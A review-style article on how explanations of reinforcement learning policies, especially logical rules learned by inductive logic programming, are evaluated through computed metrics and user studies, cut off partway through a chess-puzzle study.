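# Measuring how well logical rules explain a reinforcement learning policy: computed metrics and the limits of user studies

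## Policies, logical rules and how rules are learned from an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Engineers have used it for board games, robots and simulated driving. Training produces a policy, which maps the agent's current state to the action it takes. In many modern systems a neural network stores the policy, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why a simulated car braked at one junction and sped up at the next. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to give people such reasons.

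Some researchers record what an agent does, then use a second program to search for a short list of logical rules that would have led to the same actions, such as "slow down if a nearby car is crossing the junction". There is no settled way to check whether such rules are a good explanation. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, proposed four scores that a computer can calculate without human readers: activation rate, feature coverage, syntactic distance and semantic distance. How these scores can be interpreted depends on what the rules are and how the search finds them.

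### The agent and its policy

The usual mathematical description of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$ that gives a number for each state and action, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

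$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step ($t = 2$) adds 0.81 to the return, and a penalty of 5 on the same step subtracts 4.05. In the simplest case, the policy assigns one action to each state. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general form in which the policy gives each action a probability, so the agent can take different actions in the same state.

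Veronese and colleagues use Intersection, a task from the highway-env driving simulator, as their running example. A car has to cross a road junction while other cars, whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, approach from several directions. At each step it can slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. It loses 5 points for a collision, gains 1 for arriving, and also receives reward for keeping up a high speed. The state describes up to fifteen vehicles with six numbers each (two for position, two for velocity, and the cosine and sine of the heading), for a maximum of 90 numbers.

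The paper's text describes the agent as a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the state and outputs, for each action, an estimate of the return that would follow. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. (The captions of the paper's Intersection plots instead describe a simple tabular agent, which would keep its estimates in a table. The rule learner works the same way in either case because it only needs recorded behaviour.) The network has ninety inputs and three outputs. Someone could not find out whether the car brakes for traffic in its own lane by reading the network's weights, because no single weight represents a lane.

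### Rules and answer sets

Veronese and colleagues write their rules in answer set programming, a logic programming language. Here is a made-up rule that uses the vocabulary of the Intersection task:

```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, 20).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part on the left, here an action, is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. The variable `V` stands for any vehicle. The rule therefore means that the agent slows down if some vehicle is crossing the intersection and is less than 20 units away.

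To apply the rule, a program called a solver first replaces the variable with concrete values, which is called grounding. With vehicles numbered 0 to 14, the rule becomes fifteen ground rules. Suppose the facts are that vehicle 3 is crossing and close and that vehicle 7 is crossing but far off. Both conditions in the rule's body hold only in the copy for vehicle 3, but that is enough for the solver to derive `slower`. The facts and everything derived from them form the answer set.

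Rules can also contain negation. Add a second rule to the program:

```
faster :- not slower.
```

Here, `not slower` holds when the program cannot derive `slower`. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) explains that a lack of evidence for a statement then counts as evidence that it is false. On an empty road the program derives `faster`, but it no longer does so once the facts about vehicle 3 are added.

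The language needs a careful definition of an answer set because it allows negation. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues test a candidate set of atoms $I$ by deleting every ground rule whose body contains `not a` for some atom `a` in $I$. The candidate is an answer set if it satisfies the remaining rules and no smaller subset of it does. In the example, the facts plus `slower` are an answer set because the second rule is deleted and removing `slower` would violate the first. The facts plus both `slower` and `faster` are not an answer set, because the set still satisfies the remaining rules without `faster`.

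A policy always picks an action, whereas a rule set may derive one action, several or none. It is easy to write rules that derive two by accident. For example, the body of `faster :- obs_is_far(V, 50)` is true if any one vehicle is far away, though a casual reader may think it means "speed up if the other cars are far away". If one car is close and crossing while another is far away, both this rule and the braking rule fire.

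### From a recorded drive to training examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the form of machine learning that finds such rules from data. In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) describe the task as a search for a set of rules that generalises given examples, using given background knowledge. D'Asaro's smallest case has two examples, a clear day when a person cycles to work and a rainy day when the same person does not. The program returns `cycle :- not rain`. The statement `cycle` alone would be shorter, but it would be wrong for the rainy day.

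To apply this to a driving agent, a person must first write down a vocabulary of features, because raw coordinates are of no use to the rule learner. Veronese and colleagues chose six predicates for Intersection:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `obs_is_far(Id, Dist)` | vehicle Id is more than Dist away |
| `obs_is_close(Id, Dist)` | vehicle Id is less than Dist away |
| `obs_is_crossing(Id)` | vehicle Id is crossing the intersection |
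| `ego_is_crossing` | the agent's own car is crossing |
| `same_lane(Id)` | vehicle Id is in the agent's lane |
| `obs_front(Id)` | vehicle Id is directly in front of the agent |

The feature map is a function that takes a state and returns the set of feature facts that are true in it, called the context. When the agent sees only part of the state, the feature map takes the agent's observation instead. The action map is a function that gives each action a name. Holding speed is `idle`, slowing down is `slower` and speeding up is `faster`.

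Now take one step from a trace, the recorded sequence of state-action pairs from one run. Say that vehicle 3 is 12 units away and crossing, that vehicle 7 is 60 units ahead in the agent's lane, and that the agent brakes. With one distance fact per vehicle to keep it short, the step becomes this example:

```
#pos(e1, {slower}, {idle, faster},
     { obs_is_crossing(3). obs_is_close(3, 20).
       same_lane(7). obs_front(7). obs_is_far(7, 50). }).
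```

The example starts with the label `e1`, followed by the atoms that must appear in the answer set, the atoms that must not, and the context. Each step in a trace gives one example, with the action the agent took in the included set and the other two actions in the excluded set.

The trace doesn't fully justify the excluded set. It shows that the agent braked on this occasion, but the example treats `idle` and `faster` as wrong in this state. That is reasonable if the policy always chooses the same action in the same state. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the next visit to an identical state may produce an example that excludes braking.

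### What the search looks for

ILASP, the program that Veronese and colleagues use, stands for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs. It starts from a search space $S_M$, the set of all rules it may use. For this work the heads are actions, and the bodies combine feature predicates with comparisons between a variable and a whole number. Write $B$ for the background knowledge, which here holds only the variables and their ranges. ILASP then looks for a rule set $H$ within $S_M$ such that, for every example with included set $e^{inc}$, excluded set $e^{exc}$ and context $C$, some answer set $A$ of $B \cup H \cup C$ satisfies

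$$e^{inc} \subseteq A \quad \text{and} \quad e^{exc} \cap A = \emptyset.$$

A rule set "covers" an example if it meets this condition for that example. Among the rule sets that cover every example, ILASP selects the one with the fewest literals. A literal is an atom or its negation, and the count includes the head of each rule.

Preferring short programs favours general rules, provided there are enough examples. Law, Russo and Broda (2020) illustrate this with three coins in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*. After one round of flips, the shortest program lists how each coin landed. After a second round with a different outcome, no such list fits both observations, and ILASP returns two rules under which any coin lands on heads or tails but never both.

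Strict coverage requires the rules to derive the agent's action, and no other action, in every recorded state. Rules that satisfy it would get a perfect activation rate on the traces they were learned from, so a lower rate on those traces means the search left some examples uncovered. Veronese and colleagues state their goal in this strict form, but it is often impossible to meet for real behaviour. ILASP therefore also has a tolerant mode, in which each example can carry a penalty and the search minimises the length of the rule set plus the penalties of all the examples it fails to cover.

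A small invented case shows the difference. In ten recorded steps the context is that vehicle 3 is crossing and close; the agent brakes in nine of them and idles in one. In ten further steps the only fact is that vehicle 3 is far away, and the agent speeds up every time. The strict search has no solution, since plain rules of the kind above cannot give `slower` and `idle` separately for one and the same context. Now give every example a penalty of 1. The best rule set is

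```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(V).
faster :- obs_is_far(V, 50).
```

which has four literals and leaves one example uncovered, for a total of 5. But `slower :- obs_is_close(V, 20)` would do just as well in place of the first rule. The two versions score the same, match the recordings equally well and give the reader different reasons for braking. Nothing in the search criterion can choose between them.

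The choice of penalties also affects which rules are learned. In earlier work on Pac-Man, Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Online inductive learning from answer sets for efficient reinforcement learning exploration*, set the penalty of each example to the reward the agent collected in that episode, and learned only from a handful of the best episodes. Suppose the single idle step above came from an episode worth 50 points and all the others from episodes worth 5. A rule set with `idle` in place of `slower` would then have a total of 49 (4 plus 45), against 54 (4 plus 50) for the braking version. The search picks the lower total, so it would return rules that make the agent idle in front of a crossing car, although it braked nine times out of ten. Those rules may be sensible for imitating the agent's best games, but they are wrong as a description of what it usually does.

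The Pac-Man study used a different learner, FastLAS, which comes from the same research group as ILASP and takes almost the same input. Law and colleagues report that no version of ILASP up to 2020 coped well with very large search spaces. FastLAS avoids this problem by never writing out the whole space. According to D'Asaro, it computes for each example a small set of candidate rules from which it can still assemble a best solution. For a toy task about flying birds, ILASP lists ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given a single example, keeps one. FastLAS is less general, however, and cannot learn recursive rules or preferences, for instance.

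FastLAS also lets the user define what counts as the best rule set. It returns the shortest one only if the user specifies a penalty for each literal. If the user specifies no penalties, every rule has a penalty of zero, and D'Asaro warns against relying on which of several fitting rule sets FastLAS returns. ILASP has a built-in length criterion.

### A substitute model in a chosen vocabulary

The learned rules are a substitute for the policy, derived from the agent's behaviour, and contain no information about how the network computes its choices. Two networks that work differently inside but act alike in the recorded states would yield the same examples, so they could receive the same rules. A rule can also be wrong about the cause of an action. If crossing cars also tend to be fast, `obs_is_crossing` will predict braking very well in the recordings even if the network is responding to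 speed.

Intersection is a concrete case of this worry, because its features leave out speed. The state contains every vehicle's velocity and heading, but the six predicates use only positions. The feature map therefore returns the same context for two moments when all the cars are in identical places, even if the agent's car is crawling in one and at full speed in the other. If the agent accelerates in the first and brakes in the second, the two examples contradict each other, and no rule built from these predicates can separate them. Veronese and colleagues note that `idle` is hard to capture because holding a low speed is very different from holding a high one, and the predicates cannot express that difference.

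This gap exists partly because the method was developed to guide planning. In *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024), the rules served as hints for a planning algorithm, and the features were simple concepts that a user with basic knowledge of the domain could supply. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) assumes that the features are known in advance and states explicitly that they need not include everything relevant to the task. This is reasonable for hints, because the planner still explores other actions and can recover from a bad suggestion. But a person reading the rules as an explanation cannot tell from them that a relevant feature is missing.

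Work on rule-based explanations often conflates fidelity with comprehensibility. Fidelity usually means how often the rules give the same action as the policy, and a computer can measure it. Comprehensibility is whether a person who reads the rules can use them, for example to predict the agent's next move. Rules can have either property without the other. For example, a set with one rule for every recorded context could match a consistent set of recordings perfectly but be thousands of lines long, while the one-word program `slower` is easy to read but conveys almost nothing true about the agent.

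Researchers in this area tend to assume that learned rules are comprehensible. Meli, Mazzi and colleagues (2022) call their rules human-readable because they use human-defined features, and Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. Both arguments rest on the form of the rules rather than on evidence about readers. In a footnote, Cropper and Dumančić mention a stricter standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie, which requires a learned rule set to be accurate and to measurably improve the performance of a person who receives it.

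There is some reason to insist on that standard. Among the rules that Veronese and colleagues print for a warehouse robot task is this one, in which `ego(n)` means that the robot is carrying nothing and semicolons take the place of commas:

```
load :- V2 <= 0; V1 <= 0; ego(n);
        good_shelf(east, V2); good_shelf(south, V1).
```

They explain the rule as an instruction to load when the robot is empty-handed and stands one cell directly below a good shelf (one ready for delivery). The printed rule instead requires a good shelf to the east and a good shelf to the south, both at distance zero. Perhaps the encoding uses distance zero in two directions to mark the robot's own cell. Either way, someone who trusted the verbal explanation would expect the robot to load in the wrong place, even if the rule matched the policy every time.

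## Literature reviews: how explanations of reinforcement learning are evaluated

Asking readers to predict the robot's next action from the rule reveals a mismatch like the one in the loading rule. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning seldom do this. Of 238 papers counted, fewer than one in four included any study with people.

### How many papers involve readers

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 238 papers directly within the field, of which 55 (23%) include a user study. Saulières started from twelve earlier surveys, followed their papers' citations, and searched Google Scholar for missing papers, covering work through 2024.

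According to Saulières, two of the twelve earlier surveys also remark on how few papers run user studies. One is by Wells and Bednarz (2021), and the other is the 2024 journal version of a survey by Milani and colleagues. Saulières took papers from both, so their agreement with Saulières is not independent confirmation.

The first version of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), a separate work from Saulières's survey of the same title, had a narrower scope. It considered only published work on single agents in which the researchers named explainability or interpretability as a goal. Milani and colleagues found 92 candidates and reduced them to a sample of 49, which they call representative.

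The 23% is a share of papers, not of methods, so the share of methods that somebody has tested on people could be higher. If one team proposes a method without a user study and another team later tests it on people, the first paper is still counted as having none. Saulières mentions one such later test, a user study in which Pierson and colleagues compared several existing ways of explaining a policy, including HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises an agent's behaviour by showing selected moments of it.

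Saulières also counted the papers that compare their explanations with those of another explainable reinforcement learning method, and again found 55 of 238. Even if no paper belongs to both groups, only 110 include a user study or such a comparison, so at least 128, more than half, include neither.

### Two readings of one survey

Veronese and colleagues justify their four scores partly by describing the field as "mostly based on user studies". Taken literally, this is wrong, since about three in four papers have no user study.

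The claim makes more sense given that Veronese and colleagues count fidelity as user-centred. They write in their introduction that most approaches rely on user-centred criteria "such as fidelity, comprehensibility, and preferability", and cite the 2024 version of the Milani survey. Comprehensibility and preferability depend on people, but a computer can measure fidelity without any readers. Activation rate, the first of the four new scores, is a kind of fidelity, so it would also be user-centred under this definition.

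Other reviews divide the measures differently. In the 2022 survey, Milani and colleagues define fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. They say that relevancy (whether the explanation gives insight to a particular audience) and cognitive load (how much mental effort it takes) are hard to quantify. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Qing and colleagues, lists fidelity and the agent's return as objective measures and user confidence as a subjective one. *XRL-Bench* (2024) also separates objective measures (fidelity, stability and fairness) from subjective ones (users' mental models, satisfaction, trust and reliance).

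Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cite the same 2024 survey as Veronese and colleagues but reach the opposite conclusion. In their view, researchers overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and performance. They also argue that researchers routinely leave people out of evaluations, which Saulières's count supports. They add that researchers who do involve people mostly ask for opinions, such as how confident a participant feels.

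Veronese and colleagues also make a narrower claim that may still be true. They write that methods for summarising an agent's behaviour, for instance by selecting critical moments, are evaluated only through user studies. This is plausible for methods whose output is something to watch, but Saulières does not break the 55 user studies down by type of method, so the count can't be used to check the claim.

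Veronese and colleagues repeatedly cite two reviews to support their claim that objective criteria are lacking. The first, a 2022 field guide by Ras and colleagues, covers explainable deep learning in general. In the second, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) discuss agents that learn with human input during training. They argue in the abstract that human-centric approaches are the key to successful reinforcement learning and that earlier work has paid them too little attention. Because they call for more human involvement, their review is an odd source for Veronese and colleagues, who complain that evaluation depends too much on users.

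Among the other three quarters of papers, many report fidelity or return, as Gyevnar and Towers observe. Others only give illustrations. For example, Milani and colleagues describe how researchers often look at a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a scene that matter most to the agent's choice, and then make up a story about the agent that fits it. Some papers treat the form of the policy as sufficient evidence. Saulières lists 54 works whose policies are "inherently understandable", meaning that anyone can explain each decision by looking at the policy itself, because it is, for example, a set of rules or an equation. This definition gives researchers little reason to check whether readers understand the rules.

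Veronese and colleagues are right that the field has not agreed on computed scores, but the reason is not that it runs too many user studies. They present their own scores as a complement to evaluation with people and leave combining the two to future work.

### Experts, volunteers or a formula

Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 division helps to sort these kinds of evidence. As Saulières summarises it, evaluation can be application-grounded, human-grounded or functionally grounded.

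Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing the real task. For the Intersection car, a safety engineer might use the learned rules to look for situations where the controller brakes too late, and the researchers would count the real faults the engineer finds. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task, such as predicting from the rules whether the car will brake in a given scene. Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants. Researchers score the explanation with a formula and assume that a better score means a better explanation.

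All four scores from Veronese and colleagues are functionally grounded, so they take little effort to compute, and two laboratories with the same rules and traces should get the same number. But the formula doesn't show whether a rule set with an activation rate of 0.9 helps the engineer more than one with 0.7, which is an empirical question.

The Co-12 framework of Nauta and colleagues (2023) lists twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness, completeness and consistency, and sorts existing evaluation methods under each. Veronese and colleagues consider it tailored to feature attribution (scoring how much each input mattered) in supervised learning, and so not directly applicable to policies. But at least these three properties have an obvious meaning for rules. Correctness could mean that the rules derive the agent's actual action, completeness that they derive something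 in every situation the agent meets, and consistency that the same behaviour yields the same rules each time.

A learner's rules can be correct without being consistent. In the invented example of twenty driving steps, nothing in the search favored a braking rule about crossing cars over one about close cars. A learner that returned one rule on the first run and the other on the second would score the same on correctness both times, but badly on consistency.

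### Why there is no common score

The most basic obstacle to evaluating explanations is the lack of correct answers to check them against. The outputs of a program trained to recognise cats can be checked against labelled photographs. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that explainable reinforcement learning has no such labelled pairs. For a driving agent, no label records that braking was correct in a given state, let alone that the agent braked because a car was crossing.

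Researchers can build test cases in which they already know part of the answer. Towers and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four reward functions, one of which rewarded losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked people to work out from an explanation which goal an agent was pursuing. Saulières describes a test by Wäldchen and colleagues that used the board game Connect Four. They let an agent see only the cells that an explanation method had marked as important, and measured whether it could still win. The first test has a right answer and the second has a measurable outcome, but neither establishes the agent's reason for a single move.

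Explanations of reinforcement learning are harder to evaluate because an agent learns to maximise its return over a whole episode, so the purpose of an action may lie many steps ahead. Suppose a car slows down now because a gap will open behind the next vehicle. The rule "slow down if a vehicle is close" matches the action but doesn't explain its purpose. Researchers could instead score explanations by how well they convey the agent's current sub-goal, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label states by hand.

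Explanations also differ in what they explain and what form they take. Saulières sorted methods by target and found 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of steps. The output may be a heat map, a video clip, a decision tree or a sentence. A score that needs a predicted action works for a tree but not for a heat map. Comparison is easier within narrower groups. Saulières lists 17 works that imitate a trained policy with a decision tree and two that imitate it with rules. Since trees and rules can both give an action for any state, researchers could at least compare how well they agree with the policy.

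Even the word "fidelity" doesn't always refer to the same quantity. For interpretable policies, Qing and colleagues define it through a distance between the original policy and the interpretable one. If the distance is the share of steps on which the two disagree, the rules from the twenty-step example, which got one step wrong, have a distance of 0.05. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, describes the common procedure as removing the inputs or states that the explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance drops. Suppose a car has an average return of 2. If hiding the ten inputs that one method marks lowers the return to −3, that method has a fidelity of 5. If hiding the ten that another method marks lowers it only to 1, that method has a fidelity of 1. These values are drops in return, so they can't be compared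 with 0.05, which is a share of steps.

Veronese and colleagues criticize user studies for targeting the needs of one group. Gyevnar and Towers think an explanation has to target a particular group, because one that helps a researcher find a bug may not help an end user decide how far to trust the system. They call it counterproductive to try to meet every need at once. A computed score removes the influence of who happened to sign up for the study, but the question of who the rules are for remains. A long rule set that captures every exception might suit an engineer and be useless to a passenger, and its activation rate would be the same for both.

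Finally, researchers test their methods in different environments. Gyevnar and Towers warn that studies can't be compared without standard benchmarks, even when they use objective measures, and they want the field to move beyond toy problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. An activation rate of 0.8 may reflect very different levels of difficulty at a simulated road junction and in a warehouse, because the number of actions, the features and the length of the rules all differ.

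### Benchmarks and their reach

*XRL-Bench*, by Xiong and colleagues, combines a set of environments with ready-made explanation methods and five metrics for fidelity and stability, so that researchers can run different methods under the same conditions. But it covers only feature importance, as Saulières notes, and a set of logical rules is a different kind of explanation.

A logical rule could be converted into a list of important inputs. When the rule `slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, 20)` fires for vehicle 3, the position of vehicle 3 would count as important and the other inputs would not. But this list doesn't rank the important inputs, and the conversion has no natural way to handle a negated condition such as `not slower`. Stability is also hard to apply to rules, if it means that similar states should get similar explanations. When a crossing car moves from 20.1 to 19.9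 units away, the rule starts to fire and the explanation changes abruptly. If the agent does begin to brake at 20 units, that change is accurate, but it would lower the stability score.

Other formal proposals have similar limits. Saulières describes ten axioms by Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), one of which requires an explanation to contain only useful features, but they apply only to explanations that are subsets of an input's features. Veronese and colleagues mention LEAF, a framework for judging explanations of individual predictions, whose metrics include local fidelity and reiteration similarity. Reiteration similarity can be adapted directly to rules by running the learner again and comparing the two rule sets, but LEAF itself addresses feature attribution.

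Rosenfeld's four metrics from 2021 fit rule sets much better, although they were a conceptual proposal for explainable AI in general. In Saulières's summary, $D$ is the difference in performance between the opaque model and its substitute, $R$ measures how simple the substitute is, $F$ is the number of elements that go into the explanation, and $S$ is the stability of the method. For the two-rule program that brakes for crossing cars and speeds up when a car is far away, $R$ is 2 if simplicity is measured by counting rules, and $F$ is also 2 if the elements are features. To get $D$, one would decide what the car should do when the rules derive two actions or none, let the rules drive, and subtract their average return from the agent's. Researchers could therefore score a rule set without human readers well before 2026. Rosenfeld's metrics describe a rule set as a whole, whereas Veronese and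 colleagues calculate activation rate separately for each action and use their distances to follow how rules change during training.

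## Experiments with people: what user studies of agent explanations show and miss

User studies collect two kinds of evidence that metrics computed without readers, such as Rosenfeld's, leave out. A self-reported measure records what participants say about an explanation, such as how well they think they understood it. A task-based measure records how well they do something with it, such as predicting the agent's next action. The two measures often give different results. The experiments below used videos, images, charts and sentences as explanations rather than logical rules, but most of the measurement problems would be the same for rules.

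### Guessing what an agent wants

Towers and colleagues ran their Ms. Pacman test with 100 people and four agents, each trained on a different goal. One agent earned a point for each dot it ate, and another earned a point for each energy pill and each ghost. A third earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive, while the agent that learned to die quickly lost half a point for each one. Each participant saw a game position with an explanation of one agent's behaviour there, and tried to pick that agent's goal from a list of the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

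Each participant answered four such questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. After each set of four, participants rated their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it, all on scales from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Correct goals | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
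| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what most influences the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With 400 independent answers, guessing would score between about 21% and 29% about 95% of the time. The scores for the next-action sentence and the heat map both fall within that range.

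The reward summary's higher score comes mostly from one goal. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time and averaged about 30% on the other three. That agent was the only one that expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. Participants who saw the next-action sentences recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, or 36%. Someone who chose "survive" that often without reading the sentences would be right about this agent 36% of the time, so guessing could account for most of the 46.5%.

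The heat maps misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network, so people draw a consistent but false conclusion.

The task put two of the methods at a disadvantage because the heat map and the next-action sentence explain a single action, while the question was about a long-term goal. Their scores show that they are poor tools for identifying an agent's goal, but they may or may not be useful for something else.

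### Confidence without accuracy

A researcher who relied on the ratings would have ranked the explanations wrongly. Participants rated the next-action sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding the goal (3.50 against 3.56), although they were right about half as often with the sentence. They rated the reward summary lowest on all three scales, although it came second in accuracy.

Participants also stated their confidence after each answer. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. (Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were right, but five answers are too few to mean much.) With the next-action sentence, accuracy stayed between 28% and 30% across the three middle levels of confidence and fell to 20.8% for the 48 "very confident" answers. With the heat map, participants felt confident or very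 confident about 188 of their 400 answers and got 23.9% of those right.

Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports don't reliably show whether people can act on an explanation. They also find that participants' overall ratings don't correlate with their individual accuracy, but this evidence is weaker because each participant answered only four questions per method. Someone who guesses every time gets two or more right about 26% of the time, and that noise could hide a moderate correlation. The survey also had no attention checks after its opening comprehension questions, and some participants said the instructions confused them. The comparison between methods is more reliable because it averages over 400 answers for each. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies with other tasks, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, also found high confidence alongside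 poor performance.

### Real gains that ratings miss

Ratings can also be wrong in the other direction. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) builds explanations from a graph of which game variables influence which others in StarCraft II, a strategy game. If someone asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks, the explanation follows the graph from the action to the goal. It says that the agent built them to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. A person has to draw the graph before the program can learn how strong each influence is.

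They recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw an older kind that lists the relevant variables, one saw brief causal explanations, and one saw detailed causal explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so a participant who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

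| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Brief causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

The brief causal explanations did better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of variables (p = 0.034). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The detailed version did not do significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097).

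Madumal and colleagues also rescored the test, giving no points for "I don't know". By this scoring, people given brief causal explanations predicted about 68% of the actions correctly, compared with about 53% for people given no explanation. But they rated their own understanding only about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.497). No difference in trust was significant either. Participants did rate the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the list of variables. A study that measured only self-rated understanding would have found no significant effect.

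The same paper also reports a computed measure: the best version of the causal model predicted the StarCraft agent's actions with 94.7% accuracy. People who had studied explanations drawn from such a model reached 68%. The two tests used different situations and answer formats, so the size of the gap means little. Still, anyone who scores rules without testing readers cannot assume that a high score for the model means readers will predict the agent as well.

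### A result that is easy to overstate

*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, seems at first to show the opposite result, that people like the explanations but learn nothing from them. A semifactual explanation has the form "even if this had been different, the agent would still not have done that". Ninety people studied nine examples from a simple grid game and then predicted the agent's actions in new states without help. Those shown semifactuals from Gajcin's two new methods were right 75.00% and 77.58% of the time, compared with 68.62% for an existing method adapted from supervised learning. None of these differences was significant.

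The thesis abstract describes the new explanations as highly rated. The results chapter reports only that all three methods received ratings above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, with no significant difference between them. Some of these ratings may therefore have been below the scale's midpoint of 3.

The finding of no gain in understanding is also uncertain, because each group had only about thirty people. The chapter gives no standard deviation for individual accuracies, but suppose it is 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of thirty is then about 6.5 points, and an observed difference must be nearly 11 points to be significant in a one-tailed test at the 5% level. Such a study would miss a true advantage of nine points about six times in ten. The safest conclusion is that the experiment detected no difference in either measure.

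Gajcin ran another study on counterfactual explanations, which show a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. In this study, ratings and performance agreed. Among the 121 people who passed the attention checks, those given the new explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those given an older kind (76.19% against 70.94%, p = 0.0185), and also rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and complete. Self-reports are therefore sometimes right, but nobody can tell when without also running the prediction task.

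The participants then chose which of two agents better suited a stated preference, such as finishing cheaply or finishing fast. They chose correctly 53.17% of the time with the new explanations and 58.62% with the older ones. The difference is not significant, and guessing would give 50%. The explanations that helped people predict single actions did not help them compare whole agents. Neither of the two studies had a group without explanations, so neither can establish that any of the explanations were better than none.

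### Two tests, two answers

The choice of task affected the result in an earlier laboratory experiment as well. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition, which splits the agent's estimate of future return for an action into parts, one for each type of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

In an invented example, an agent expects attacking an enemy fort to earn 100 points for destroying it and −40 for later harm to friendly forts, a total of 60. For attacking an enemy town, it expects 70 and −5, a total of 65, so it attacks the town. The totals alone would show only that the town is slightly better, while bars for the separate parts show that the agent preferred it because it expected less harm to friendly forts.

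The participants were 124 students, none of them in computer science, who each spent up to two hours in the laboratory. They followed an agent through 14 decisions in a strategy game built for the study. At each decision, they predicted which quarter of the map the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Along with the agent's action, one group saw reward bars explaining it, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions with a rubric.

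Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better on the written descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The results for predictions were less clear. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some participants said they had tried to consider everything on the screen, while people without explanations predicted correctly using a simple idea, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy.

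Anderson and colleagues warn that averaging over such different situations cancels out the effects. A team might have reported that the explanations were useless if it had collected only predictions, or recommended showing people as much as possible if it had collected only essays.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A good way to test a rating is to give people an explanation with no content and see whether the rating drops. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, did this with chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. During practice, a program recommended a move after each mistake. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a "placebic" explanation, which looks like a reason but adds no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The last group got an actionable explanation instead, such as "This forks the king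 and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

The score for a puzzle rewarded both speed and few mistakes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

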